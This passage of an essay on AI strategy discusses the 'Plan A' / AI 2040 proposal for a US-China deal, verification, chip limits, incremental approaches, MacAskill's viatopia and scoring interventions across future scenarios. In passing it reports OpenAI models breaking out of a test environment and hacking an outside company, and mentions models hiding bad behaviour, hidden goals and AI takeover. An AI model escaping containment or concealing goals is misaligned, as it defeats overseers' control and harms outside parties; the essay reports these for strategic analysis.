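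h × 0.5 + (1 − h) × 0.9p < p.

The left-hand side is the expected risk after one more year, including the chance that the deal breaks during that year. With h at 6%, the best wait is nine years, by which time the risk of going ahead has fallen to about 19%. With h at 3%, the best wait is 14 years. If the deal could never break, the two countries should keep waiting for as long as research kept reducing the risk.

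Planners can work backwards from a target date to a speed. Plan A needs AI to reach the level of the best human experts by about 2035, to leave several years for studying alignment with its help. If the limit is on course to reach that level in 2032, governments should raise it more slowly. If it is on course for 2045, they should raise it faster. So for the same target, "slow down" is good advice only if the limit is rising too fast. The AI Futures Project regards its dates as provisional, and says it would recommend a slower or faster pace if the balance of risks changed.

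The deadline that hidden chips impose is especially uncertain. The reply below Zvi's essay assumed that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, estimates that a tenth of the computing power would make the final acceleration towards superintelligence six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Suppose a leading laboratory would have taken one year to complete this stage. If the same relationship holds at smaller scales, the secret project would take

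6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14 years.

It would take about 6 years at one end of the range and about 22 at the other. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo guessed that the slowdown was about threefold, which gives only 5 years. Whether the plan has a decade to spare therefore depends heavily on a figure that its authors are unsure of.

They are also unsure how many chips China could hide. A supplement to the plan estimates, again with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The reply gave about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. By these estimates, the deal is much more likely to fail because of politics than because of secret cheating.

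Some critics accept the reasoning but want a much longer delay. In the discussion below *AI 2040*, one of them proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would need ten to twenty years to rebuild, which would give them time to revive the agreement. This would make a collapse less dangerous. In the calculation above, if the risk after a collapse were 30% instead of 50%, the best wait would rise from nine years to 14. Kokotajlo replied that the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter more in a world where nobody else had any.

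In the plan, most of the reasons to hurry also disappear after 2040, because trustworthy AI systems then guard against coups, cheating and nuclear war. Alexander says that if those systems wanted to take until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should let them.

### A standard for other proposals

Alexander asked Kokotajlo why anyone would publish something so strange. The answer he remembers best is that Plan A is meant to set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician wants to ban data centres, weaken safety rules to compete with China or pay for job retraining, voters should ask what outcome the proposal would lead to. If the politician has no answer, or the outcome is worse than Plan A's, voters should demand something better.

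This is a reasonable demand of anyone who offers a complete strategy. A candidate who promises to win the race should be able to say what winning would allow the country to do. The demand is less reasonable for a small measure such as a retraining scheme, which may help workers for five years under almost any national strategy. Its supporters need not explain how humanity will govern superintelligence. The AI Futures Project accepts this to some extent, since it says its method is most useful for "grand plan" proposals.

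The comparison can also unfairly favour an ambitious plan, because a good ending is easier to describe than to reach. By August, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance that the United States would adopt Plan A from 15% to 18%, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked an outside company. A less attractive plan with twice the chance of adoption might do more good. Voters should therefore compare proposals by what each would probably achieve, including what happens if it fails, rather than by their intended endings.

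The AI Futures Project says nobody has worked out an alternative to Plan A in nearly as much depth, and it invites scenarios for an indefinite halt, limits on each country's chips, or a single international project. Until people write them, readers can't tell how much of Plan A's apparent advantage comes from its content and how much from its detail.

### Whether governments would do it

Most objections to the plan are political. One reader of the announcement argued that politicians don't connect AI with China in the way the story assumes, and that superintelligence sounds absurd to a typical presidential candidate. Zvi answers that crises quickly change what is possible. In January 2020, almost nobody expected governments to keep people at home for months and hand out trillions of dollars. The pandemic is good evidence that governments take drastic steps when frightened. However, each government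 could adopt pandemic measures without a rival's agreement, while Plan A needs two rivals to be frightened at the same time.

Since July, about 1,000 employees of AI companies have signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries, Kokotajlo told Lawfare. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. This makes Plan D look less inevitable, but it doesn't show that China would agree to anything.

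The same reader asked why the American government would not take over the AI companies. It has legal powers it could use, the companies are unpopular, and a candidate who promised a takeover would have the simplest message in the race. The reader doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Kokotajlo also worries about this. He calls several leading companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen" because a president could nationalise them all, so he wants companies in other countries to catch up.

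But catching up takes years, and a government takeover could happen before the deal is signed. Inspection would still be possible, since auditors can visit a government data centre as well as a private one. Publication would probably be harder to preserve, because a government that had just seized the most powerful technology in the world would be unlikely to want to share its methods with everyone. Much of the plan's protection against concentrated power depends on this sharing.

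### Who gives up what

Verification lets each country see whether the other is keeping its promises, but it doesn't settle what they should promise. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most attractive to Beijing, which would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

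Under the deal, the United States would concede most of its lead over China in AI computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, reports that the US share of the world's total falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. America's advantage therefore shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one. Davidson fears that if the deal then broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today.

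Economic growth also needs limits. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 150% a year while the other grows by 100%, the first will be about nine times as large after ten years and could overwhelm its rival. The plan therefore confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor and caps the number of new chips and robots. Kokotajlo expects countries to settle on limits such as one doubling of the economy each year.

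Negotiators need a way to measure whatever they cap. They can compare chips by calculations per second, but the AI Futures Project admits that there is no equally natural measure for robots. Negotiators also have to choose a starting point, because the leader keeps its lead if allowances are proportional to what each country already has, but loses it if they are equal. Zvi accepts that acceptable terms will be difficult to find at best, but replies that countries with a lot to gain from a deal often reach one. This argument is more convincing while each side thinks it might lose, because countries can more easily agree to split a prize before they know who will win it.

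### If superintelligence is not near

The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, wanted more attention to a world in which AI systems stop speeding up their own development. In that world, slowing AI would delay useful inventions for no good reason.

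Alexander concedes that if AI is only going to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. Zvi likewise tells people who don't expect superintelligence soon to oppose the plan.

They may be conceding too much, because a limit on capability doesn't slow progress until AI reaches it. If progress stalled well below the limit in 2031, companies could keep improving their products as fast as they were able. Society would still bear the costs of inspections, moving the chips and lost trade secrets, which could be large, but it would not lose a decade of invention. The objection is stronger against Plan S, which stops frontier development whether or not anything dangerous is close.

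Other critics think the plan is too optimistic about alignment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people who study alignment with AI assistance to reach wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether.

### Half a plan

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, considers Plan A fairly robust to partial or poor implementation. He thinks verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves, and that a weak version of the plan could develop into a better one.

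Davidson is more worried about a full version that later breaks down. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists making progress reversible among the plan's four principles. To achieve this, the plan gives each country a way to destroy the other's new data centres, either through kill switches or because the Americans build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese build theirs in Canada. Davidson doubts that either country would use this power. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, but here a country that caught its rival cheating would have to destroy the rival's data centres knowing that it would lose its own. If it hesitated, the chips built up under the deal could make the new race faster than the old one.

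Greenblatt and Davidson can both be right, because some parts of the plan are safer than others to adopt alone. Inspectors who can see only half of the data centres still make cheating harder. But publishing research without an enforceable limit might just help everyone develop AI faster. Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, has accepted that slowing algorithmic progress will depend mostly on regulators, because transparency can't be relied on to do it.

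A critic writing below *AI 2040* doubts that they could. He imagines an Indian company publishing an account of a new training method that is too vague. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre's effect on fish. By the time the staff are sure the method is dangerous, companies in several countries have copied it. He thinks such regulation would slow progress by no more than half, and he would rather control chips and factories, which governments can count.

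### Someone with one small piece

Very few people can negotiate with China, but many can fund equipment or a research project. The AI Futures Project suggests that these funders write out the future they expect, then add their measure to it. A small measure need not change the ending. If it changes nothing at all, they should look for a scenario in which it would matter, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their expectations to reach it.

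The funder's verification grant does well on this test. It matters in any future where the two governments want a deal but would otherwise need another one or two years to prepare for it. The plan also shows that the money is worth much more before 2029 than after, which someone who knew only that verification was "good" might miss.

In the AI 2040 story, development resumes in January 2030 because the two countries quickly become confident that nobody can steal the models. AI 2040 says that the date could slip, but that governments would eventually have to agree on whether theft was preventable. A security grant might therefore affect when the pause can end, as well as prevent thefts in the meantime.

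A funder can also support one part of the plan on its own merits. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* makes this kind of case for publishing research, because people could learn which practices are frightening and stop using them. The funder should then check which other parts of the plan make it safe, such as an enforceable limit on what companies do with the methods they read about.

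However, the story is not a reliable guide to the value of every small measure. A congressional aide who relied on it in July would have concluded that domestic regulation hardly mattered before a deal with China, but a few weeks later Kokotajlo believed the opposite.

Research may be the best opportunity for people with little money or influence, because the plan depends on several numbers that nobody has studied closely. The AI Futures Project asks for better evidence on how quickly international agreements decline and how to prevent that decline. In the calculation above, halving the yearly chance of collapse lengthened the best wait by five years. If a historian of arms control found a way to do that, the AI Futures Project should favor a longer wait.

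## Working without a final target: incremental steps and waystations

Kokotajlo changed his mind about domestic regulation within weeks of publishing a plan that runs to 2040. People who see this as a sign that no one can foresee much may prefer to fix what is plainly wrong today and watch what happens before choosing the next step.

Karl Popper called this piecemeal social engineering. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he contrasted it with the schemes for redesigning a whole society that he found in Plato and Marx. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he also traced totalitarianism to appealing but false ideas. He favoured small steps mainly because governments can learn from them. A government that changes one institution can compare the result with what it expected and reverse the change if it did harm, but if it changes everything at once, it can't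 tell which measure caused which result. *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper’s Piecemeal Engineering* (Afisi, 2020) stresses that Popper admired bold theories but wanted cautious action, with people free to criticise every change. Ezeugwu (2020) examines how the method might work in Nigeria and values it for spending limited resources on people's most urgent needs.

The futurist Kevin Kelly coined the word "protopia" in 2011 for a future that is slightly better than the present, perhaps by 1% or 2% a year. He calls it "more a direction than a destination". A 1% gain is hard to notice in a single year, but if one could put a number on progress, 300 years of compounding would make the world about 20 times better. Kelly expects every invention to create new problems, as ships create shipwrecks, but he thinks people still benefit overall because each invention also gives them a few more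 choices about how to live.

Kelly judges a step by whether it increases or reduces options. He also concedes that protopia works only if small gains keep compounding without interruption, so he wants institutions that track asteroids and monitor nuclear weapons.

The concession matters a good deal for AI. Suppose the world improves by 1% a year but also runs a yearly risk h of losing everything for good. Its expected value then changes each year by a factor of

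1.01 × (1 − h),

so a risk of about 1% a year cancels all the progress. A technology that doubles the rate of improvement to 2% is a bad bargain if it adds more than about one percentage point to the yearly risk. People can measure the improvement, but they may not notice the risk until it is too late. Popper's method relies on people noticing their mistakes and surviving them. It suits a rule on reporting security breaches, which a regulator can tighten or drop after a year. It is much less help to someone deciding whether to switch on a system that they might be unable to switch off.

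### A playbook of four moves

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky proposed working on catastrophic risks without a detailed plan, using a "playbook" of moves that people can try at the same time, putting more effort into whatever works. He thought a plan was less necessary for AI than for starting a company. A company certainly won't get started if its founder does nothing, but he thought humanity had some real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people worried about it achieved very little from then on.

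One move was alignment research, where a small success might be a single convincing demonstration that a model had hidden its bad behaviour, and a great one would be a cheap technique that works even on systems far more capable than people. Another was standards and monitoring. Even a weak voluntary standard might lead companies to put more into safety, and governments might later adopt it and enforce it abroad. Karnofsky also wanted a successful but careful AI company, which could set an example for others and might one day use a lead of several months for automated safety research.

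His last move was information security, which could make stealing a model slow and unreliable. He admitted that it fit the pattern less well. The only great success he could suggest was an environment secure enough to contain misaligned AI more capable than people, and he called that somewhat far-fetched.

A playbook is attractive because it can still reduce risk when one of its moves fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% and each of four moves removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together, they reduce the risk to 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 26%. If one of them achieves nothing, the risk still falls to about 29%. By contrast, one failure can ruin a plan with a chain of necessary steps, such as the US national project.

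But this assumes that no move does harm. Karnofsky thought the careful company was the trickiest of the four, because an AI company can do almost unlimited damage and outsiders can't easily tell whether to trust its leaders. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned significant stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If supporting such a company raises the remaining risk by a fifth instead of lowering it, the total rises from 29% back to 35%. A funder with a playbook therefore still has to work out whether each move helps or harms.

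Karnofsky thought these kinds of work were about as much of a plan as people needed. Someone who expects humanity to fail unless several unlikely things go right together will disagree, because a small success in one area may then achieve nothing. Karnofsky also thought most people could choose between these kinds of work by personal fit. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a career, but it doesn't help a funder who could pay for any of them.

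### Competence at the margin

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, gives funders more to go on. He separates the difficulty of keeping control of AI, which people can't change, from civilisation's competence at dealing with it, which they can. Let pᵢ be the probability that the problem has difficulty i, and cᵢ the chance that civilisation avoids failure at that difficulty. The overall chance of avoiding failure is

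Σ pᵢcᵢ.

Suppose the problem is easy with probability 50%, moderate with probability 30% and very hard with probability 20%, and that civilisation's chances in these cases are 90%, 50% and 5%. Its overall chance is then 61%. A grant that raises the moderate figure by ten percentage points adds 3 points to the total, while a grant that raises the very hard figure by the same amount adds only 2. This is why Carlsmith doesn't think people should put all their effort into guaranteeing safety in the worst case. But he finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to strategies that amount to accepting death if it is. If the probabilities of moderate and very hard were swapped, the second grant would be better.

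Carlsmith divides competence into three main factors. Safety progress raises the level of AI capability that developers can handle safely, risk evaluation lets them find that level, and capability restraint keeps them below it. He compares the task to exploring a dark cave that contains patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. The value of improving one factor therefore depends on the others. For example, better risk evaluation does little good if developers can't stop when they find that the next step is unsafe.

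In these terms, the funder's verification technology and cybersecurity grants would both mainly support restraint.

Carlsmith also suggests aiming for waystations, intermediate states that make later progress easier. His examples include a global pause, AI systems that can safely do alignment research, and "enhanced" human thinkers, perhaps copies of human brains that run on computers. He understands the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to favour a pause followed by enhanced humans, who would then work out alignment.

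This approach is only partly directional. Anyone who picks a waystation has to explain why the path gets easier from there, and Carlsmith accepts that people who reach one must still work out the rest of the route. He also has two end states in mind. Ideally, humanity keeps control and gains the main benefits of superintelligence. Failing that, it keeps control but gives up some of those benefits. He leaves open what sort of society should follow.

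A waystation may also be dangerous. In a footnote, Carlsmith questions whether enhanced humans would be safe. He thinks people can live comfortably with one another mainly because society limits what any individual can do. History doesn't show that humans routinely refuse to seize power when they have a good chance of succeeding, and a copied mind that thinks much faster than everyone else might have such a chance.

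### What counts as viatopia

MacAskill's viatopia is a waystation for society as a whole. A footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* makes the idea precise. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". That outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge it today. If V* is its value, the target set T contains every society s for which

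E[V | s] ≥ 0.5 × V*.

Viatopia is therefore an end-state test applied to an intermediate state, and a demanding one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation would on average achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible futures. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90% = 72%. Today's society would have an expected value of 8%, so reaching viatopia would mean improving its prospects more than sixfold. MacAskill doesn't conclude that work on quality should come before work on survival, because quality may be much harder to influence.

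The formula counts some odd societies as viatopias. A society with a 55% chance of the best feasible future and a 45% chance of extinction qualifies, because its expected value is 55% of the best. So does one that is certain to end up exactly half as good as it could be, even though MacAskill wants a viatopia to be on track for a near-best future, meaning one at least 90% as good as the best. For people who don't think value can be measured on such a scale, he offers an alternative definition that requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This definition excludes both cases and is probably better even for people who accept the scale.

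MacAskill uses societal primary goods to describe a viatopia in more practical terms. He models them on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", things such as health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. The societal goods Forethought lists are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

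MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many futures possible, and its members should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time, and decision-making should help people realise what they value. The arrangements should also be hard for anyone to overturn. He calls the whole list provisional.

One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what the best society would be. Early discussions suggested that this might take 10,000 years or more. MacAskill now thinks superintelligence could do much of the thinking quickly, so his definition doesn't specify a length. Another version is Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals and anyone may leave theirs.

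In a February 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked whether viatopia was slightly vacuous, since it seemed only to recommend getting somewhere from which a good future was likely. MacAskill replied that he meant it as a framework, but that it still rules out some strategies. He said a utopian might build an AI that follows one moral theory and hand the world over to it, while someone who only solves visible problems might rush to superintelligence to end disease, and viatopia rules out both. Wiblin pointed out that the risk of AI soon killing everyone is a near-term problem too. MacAskill repeated his argument that solving problems one by one gives no way to rank them.

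This is a little unfair to Kelly, who already wants to keep options open and prevent disasters. The difference is clearer for measures that bring no visible improvement. In the interview, MacAskill suggested banning settlement of other star systems before 2100, which a protopian would have little reason to think about today. His reasons were that whoever arrives first may be impossible to dislodge and that humanity isn't yet ready to decide who should own space.

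MacAskill also concedes that the idea may be unnecessary. If a wonderful future requires only ending obvious evils such as poverty and dictatorship, society will probably pass through viatopia without aiming for it. He and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think the best futures are a much narrower target than that.

### The value of choosing later

The usual reason for keeping options open is option value, the benefit of choosing later with better information. Suppose humanity must eventually make an irreversible choice between two futures. One is worth 10 and the other nothing, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now is worth 5 on average. If a period of reflection would let people identify the better future with probability 0.8, waiting is worth 8 on average, before subtracting any losses from waiting.

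Let r be the chance that something takes the choice away in the meantime, for example a coup that leaves humanity with the worthless future. Waiting is better as long as

(1 − r) × 8 > 5,

which means that r must be below 37.5%.

Waiting helps only if people learn from reflection and act on what they learn. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that many people accept the arguments for vegetarianism or for giving to charity but don't act on them. If humanity follows its conclusions only half the time and otherwise chooses at random, it will choose the better future 65% of the time, and the highest acceptable r falls to about 23%.

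Most of MacAskill's further conditions make sense as ways to protect this value. Reflection and good debate raise the chance of finding the right answer, sound decision-making raises the chance of acting on it, and stability lowers r. A funder who keeps options open but does nothing to improve the eventual choice may gain very little.

One reader of the viatopia essay proposed that society should never treat any answer as final and should always stay open to something better, which would avoid a permanent mistake. But keeping an option open adds no value if nobody will ever use it, so a society that meant to stay in viatopia forever would have to be worth living in for its own sake.

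### Speeding up or slowing down

The goal of keeping options open isn't enough to determine how fast AI should arrive. Delaying superintelligence preserves the option of building it differently or not at all, but people who die during the delay lose all their options. The main argument for delay is that humanity can end a delay but probably can't undo superintelligence. This argument is weaker if the delay might become permanent, or if it allows a more reckless developer to build superintelligence first.

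Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay by MacAskill, recommends keeping options open by slowing the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. But when Wiblin asked him why he wasn't campaigning for a pause, MacAskill said the proposals he had seen looked counterproductive.

MacAskill objected to an immediate ban on new training runs because chip factories would keep working during the ban. If the stock of chips doubled every year, for example, a two-year pause would leave four times as many chips for whoever restarted first, and AI would then improve faster during the most dangerous period. For the same reason, he would like better algorithms to arrive sooner, while there are fewer chips to run them on. He also expected companies and countries that are behind, such as Meta, xAI and China, to use the pause to catch up. He found the leading companies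 surprisingly sensible, although he had started with low expectations.

He does want to slow down, and perhaps pause, once AI can do much of AI research. Like Bostrom, he expects researchers to learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones. AI could also help with safety by then, and more governments would understand the danger. He suggested that a panel including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and perhaps some sceptics, could announce that the explosion had begun. Countries would then hold a convention to decide what to do.

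Supporters of an immediate pause can share MacAskill's target completely and still disagree with him about chips, rivals and timing. They can reply that a pause could cover chip production too. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this was more promising, but that factories and power stations would still be ready to restart and the laggards would still catch up. A more serious worry is that AI capable of transforming safety research may be very close to AI capable of taking over, which would leave little time to use the first before facing the second. His advice, given in February 2026, also holds only for a limited time, because by his own account the case for slowing down gets stronger as AI takes over more of AI research.

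MacAskill's last reason was that other measures are cheaper and more likely to happen than a pause. For example, the US government could require each leading developer to write down what its AI is meant to do and to provide strong evidence that the AI has no hidden goals. Wiblin thought somebody should still prepare for a pause, and MacAskill agreed. He wanted governments to track computing power, and imagined the United States and China bringing chips to Switzerland and destroying them together.

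This gives the funder a good reason to support verification technology, which gives governments the option of a pause without committing them to one. The advice is much less clear for export controls, because a wider US lead gives the United States more options and China fewer.

### When the goods conflict

Abundance and low risk conflict whenever faster AI development would increase both wealth and danger. The societal primary goods, like the desiderata of Bostrom and colleagues, have no weights for settling such conflicts. MacAskill thinks avoiding lock-in to a terrible future matters more than getting the benefits of AI a little sooner, but this depends on his view of how much is at stake in the long run. People who care mainly about those now alive, as in Bostrom's timing models, needn't agree.

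Stability conflicts with openness in a different way. Wiblin observed that MacAskill wants to lock in an open-ended process but not any particular outcome. If lock-in is easy, someone else can just as easily lock in an outcome, and if it is hard, neither the process nor the outcome will last. MacAskill acknowledged the tension. He uses "lock-out" for a commitment that keeps later choices open, such as a constitution that protects free speech or his proposed ban on settling other stars.

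But someone has to enforce a lock-out, and the power to stop every spacecraft until 2100 could be used for many other purposes. Forethought suggests making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, which would help if the institution in charge gave up its powers on the agreed date.

The distribution of power raises a similar problem. Some people who worry about extinction want very few actors, or only one, to control the most dangerous technologies. MacAskill wants power to be widely distributed, because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and little reason to reconsider them. If governments do build superintelligence, he would therefore prefer a coalition of democracies to the United States alone. If each of five democracies in a coalition had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition, the chance of all five doing so would be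 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The real figure would be higher, because the same technology and crises would put pressure on all of them at once.

MacAskill's biggest worry about distributed power is extortion. If people who care about animals paid farmers to close factory farms, someone could threaten to open a worse one unless they paid again. His preference for distributed power is also in tension with his objection that a pause would let more developers reach the frontier. He can reply that those developers are less scrupulous, but then the case for spreading power depends on who would receive it.

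### Who has to agree

In a comment on the viatopia essay, one reader objected to MacAskill's use of "we". The reader argued that humanity would already have had a productive discussion about where it wanted to go if it were able to, and that expecting a consensus is itself utopian. A related criticism predates the term "viatopia". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a response to one of MacAskill's books, accuses him and his movement of claiming the authority to legislate for humanity without its consent.

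A waystation needs less agreement than a utopia. In the interview, Wiblin compared it to founding a country, where people may settle on a procedure before they agree on any laws. MacAskill liked the analogy and recalled that about 40 people debated the US constitution for about three months. The example also supports his critics, because it shows that an open-ended process can protect a serious injustice for the benefit of the people who designed the process. Women and enslaved people had no delegates, and the constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

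Not everything on MacAskill's list is useful to everyone, either. Almost any group can use wealth or safety from catastrophe, whatever it believes, but the same isn't true of reflection. MacAskill acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that some religious believers might refuse to consider arguments that could weaken their faith. Someone who is certain of the truth has no reason to want a society that encourages their children to question it. Nozick's meta-utopia would let such people live in their own communities, but they would then do less of the reflecting that MacAskill is counting on.

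## Comparing interventions across several target worlds

A funder who finds several targets persuasive and cannot choose between them can still compare interventions by scoring each one under every target. An intervention that scores well under all of them is worth backing whichever target is right, but backing one that scores well under only a single target also requires a strong case for that target.

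Comparing interventions across several target worlds is closely related to scenario planning, a group of methods for judging strategies against several plausible futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* explains that planners build these futures from "strategic parameters", the features of the world they are unsure about. Planners can reason about a few futures directly but need more complicated methods for many, and the number grows quickly with each added parameter. Three parameters with three settings each give 27 futures, so anyone who scores by hand has to leave most of them out.

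### Scoring the three proposals

Suppose the funder takes three targets seriously. In a US-led world, the United States reaches powerful AI well ahead of everyone else and sets the terms. In a balance of power, several states have powerful AI and none can dominate the others. In an agreed halt, governments stop development at some threshold and check one another's compliance. The funder scores each proposal by how much it would help under each target, with 0 for no difference and a negative number for harm. The scores here are invented.

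| Intervention | US-led world | Balance of power | Agreed halt | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at AI developers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wider US lead | 3 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Verification technology | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A wider lead serves American dominance and works against the other two targets, while verification helps only where governments need to check one another. (Whether chip controls really widen the lead is a separate question.)

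Let w be the probability that the US-led world is the right target, considering both how good it would be and whether anyone could reach it. If the funder splits the remaining probability equally between the other two, the expected scores are

cybersecurity: 2w + (2 + 1)(1 − w)/2 = 1.5 + 0.5w

wider US lead: 3w − (2 + 1)(1 − w)/2 = 4.5w − 1.5

verification: (2 + 4)(1 − w)/2 = 3 − 3w.

Verification has the highest expected score when w is below 0.43, cybersecurity when w is between 0.43 and 0.75, and the wider lead when w is above 0.75. A funder who thinks the three targets are equally likely should therefore choose verification, which scores 2, compared with 1.67 for cybersecurity and 0 for the wider lead.

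A probability above 0.75 is high for a single target. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh's conditions for a plan built around one dominant power include that algorithmic secrets spread slowly enough to keep reckless developers from deploying powerful systems of their own, and that the dominant power eventually shares the benefits with other countries. If someone thinks both conditions are necessary and gives each an independent 80% chance, w can't be higher than 0.64. Parikh thinks the plan makes most sense for people who are highly confident that the dominant power would behave much better than others, or who are very worried about many people having access to powerful AI.

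The width of the middle range, where cybersecurity is best, also depends on how the funder divides the remaining probability. If all of it goes to the halt, cybersecurity is best only between w = 0.6 and 0.67, with verification best below that range and the wider lead best above it. If all of it goes to the balance of power, cybersecurity is best for any w between 0 and 0.8. The funder therefore has to consider how likely a halt is compared with a balance of power, even if their recurring disagreement with colleagues is about American leadership.

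Some people will say that nobody can put a number on w. *Strategy in four worlds* distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can give them probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't know the possible outcomes. Expected values suit cases of risk. A funder who has a list of worlds but no probabilities is between the two, and could use the worst-case rule, which picks the intervention whose lowest score is highest. Under this rule the funder would pick cybersecurity, whose lowest score is 1.

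Another cautious rule is to minimize the largest regret, the gap between an intervention's score in a world and the best score available there. Cybersecurity's largest regret is 3, in the halt, where it scores 1 and verification scores 4. Verification's largest regret is also 3, in the US-led world, so this rule gives a funder who mainly fears missing a great opportunity no reason to prefer cybersecurity to verification. The wider lead's largest regret is 5, and both rules count against it.

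### Nine visions, five futures and 53 goals

Three groups have made comparisons of this kind, or collected the material for one, with real policies.

Delaney and colleagues began with nine strategic visions, each meant to deal with three severe risks: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war caused by competition over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power in a few hands. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, part of a course on AI governance, places the nine on two axes, private to government control and centralised to distributed development. Delaney and colleagues rated each vision on the three risks and on feasibility, and called the ratings subjective. They then asked how desirable various policy objectives would be under each vision.

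Cybersecurity looked valuable in almost every target world. A larger American lead was judged only "less valuable" in visions of a balance of power, which is milder than the −2 in the matrix. If that score were 0 instead, the larger lead would become the best choice at w = 0.67 rather than 0.75. A funder who accepts the milder judgement still needs considerable confidence in American leadership to back export controls, but less than with a score of −2.

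In *AI Preparedness* (2026), the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, tested policies against five scenarios from its earlier work. In Plateau, progress slows and AI spreads gradually. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete and neglect safety. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own improvement.

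The staff started with more than forty policies. Seven of them independently scored each policy from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or might backfire. They also recorded how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their ten favourites. They flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more of them saw serious risks in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on the scenario. Twenty policies remained, including a unified European capital market and a "CERN for AI".

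Two of the twenty resemble the funder's proposals. CFG judged AI-powered cyber defence critical in Arms Race and Takeoff, essential in Big AI, important in Diplomacy and valuable in Plateau. This intervention is broader than the funder's grant because it would protect power grids, governments and key industries as well as AI. A proposal for high-security data centres, which would protect models from theft, also did well in all five scenarios. CFG judged verification technology essential in Arms Race and Diplomacy, important in Takeoff, of moderate value in Big AI and less needed in Plateau. It still saw a reason to build the technology during a plateau, when the stakes are low, so that it is ready if the situation changes.

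CFG also argues that Europe in particular has a reason to build it, because the United States and China can't credibly check each other and an outsider with the right equipment could be useful to both. CFG concedes that both countries would have to accept this, and that Europe could seem to be taking sides if it inspected one more than the other.

A scenario is something that might happen to the funder, whereas a target is something the funder tries to bring about. Nobody aims for an arms race, but people should still ask whether their policies would help in one. A high score across CFG's five scenarios shows that a policy would benefit Europe in all of them, but not that it makes any good outcome more likely. For example, secure data centres are valuable in an arms race partly because they help a country compete, which does little for someone trying to prevent the race.

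Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* collected opinions from across the field. Open Philanthropy commissioned it, hoping to reduce the lack of strategic clarity that Muehlhauser had complained about. In October and November 2022, the think tank invited 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and could suggest others. They also described their theory of victory, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and said when they expected transformative AI.

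The combination of questions is clever because it lets respondents supply the columns of the matrix. An analyst can sort people by their theory of victory and see whether a goal is popular in every group or in only one. But Rethink Priorities did not publish the results. It shares a summary with people who request access and expects them to follow rules about passing it on, so the public can see the survey's design but not which goals were popular. One reader who had seen the list and the responses valued it mainly for showing how many different things people could work on.

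### What experts agreed on in 2023

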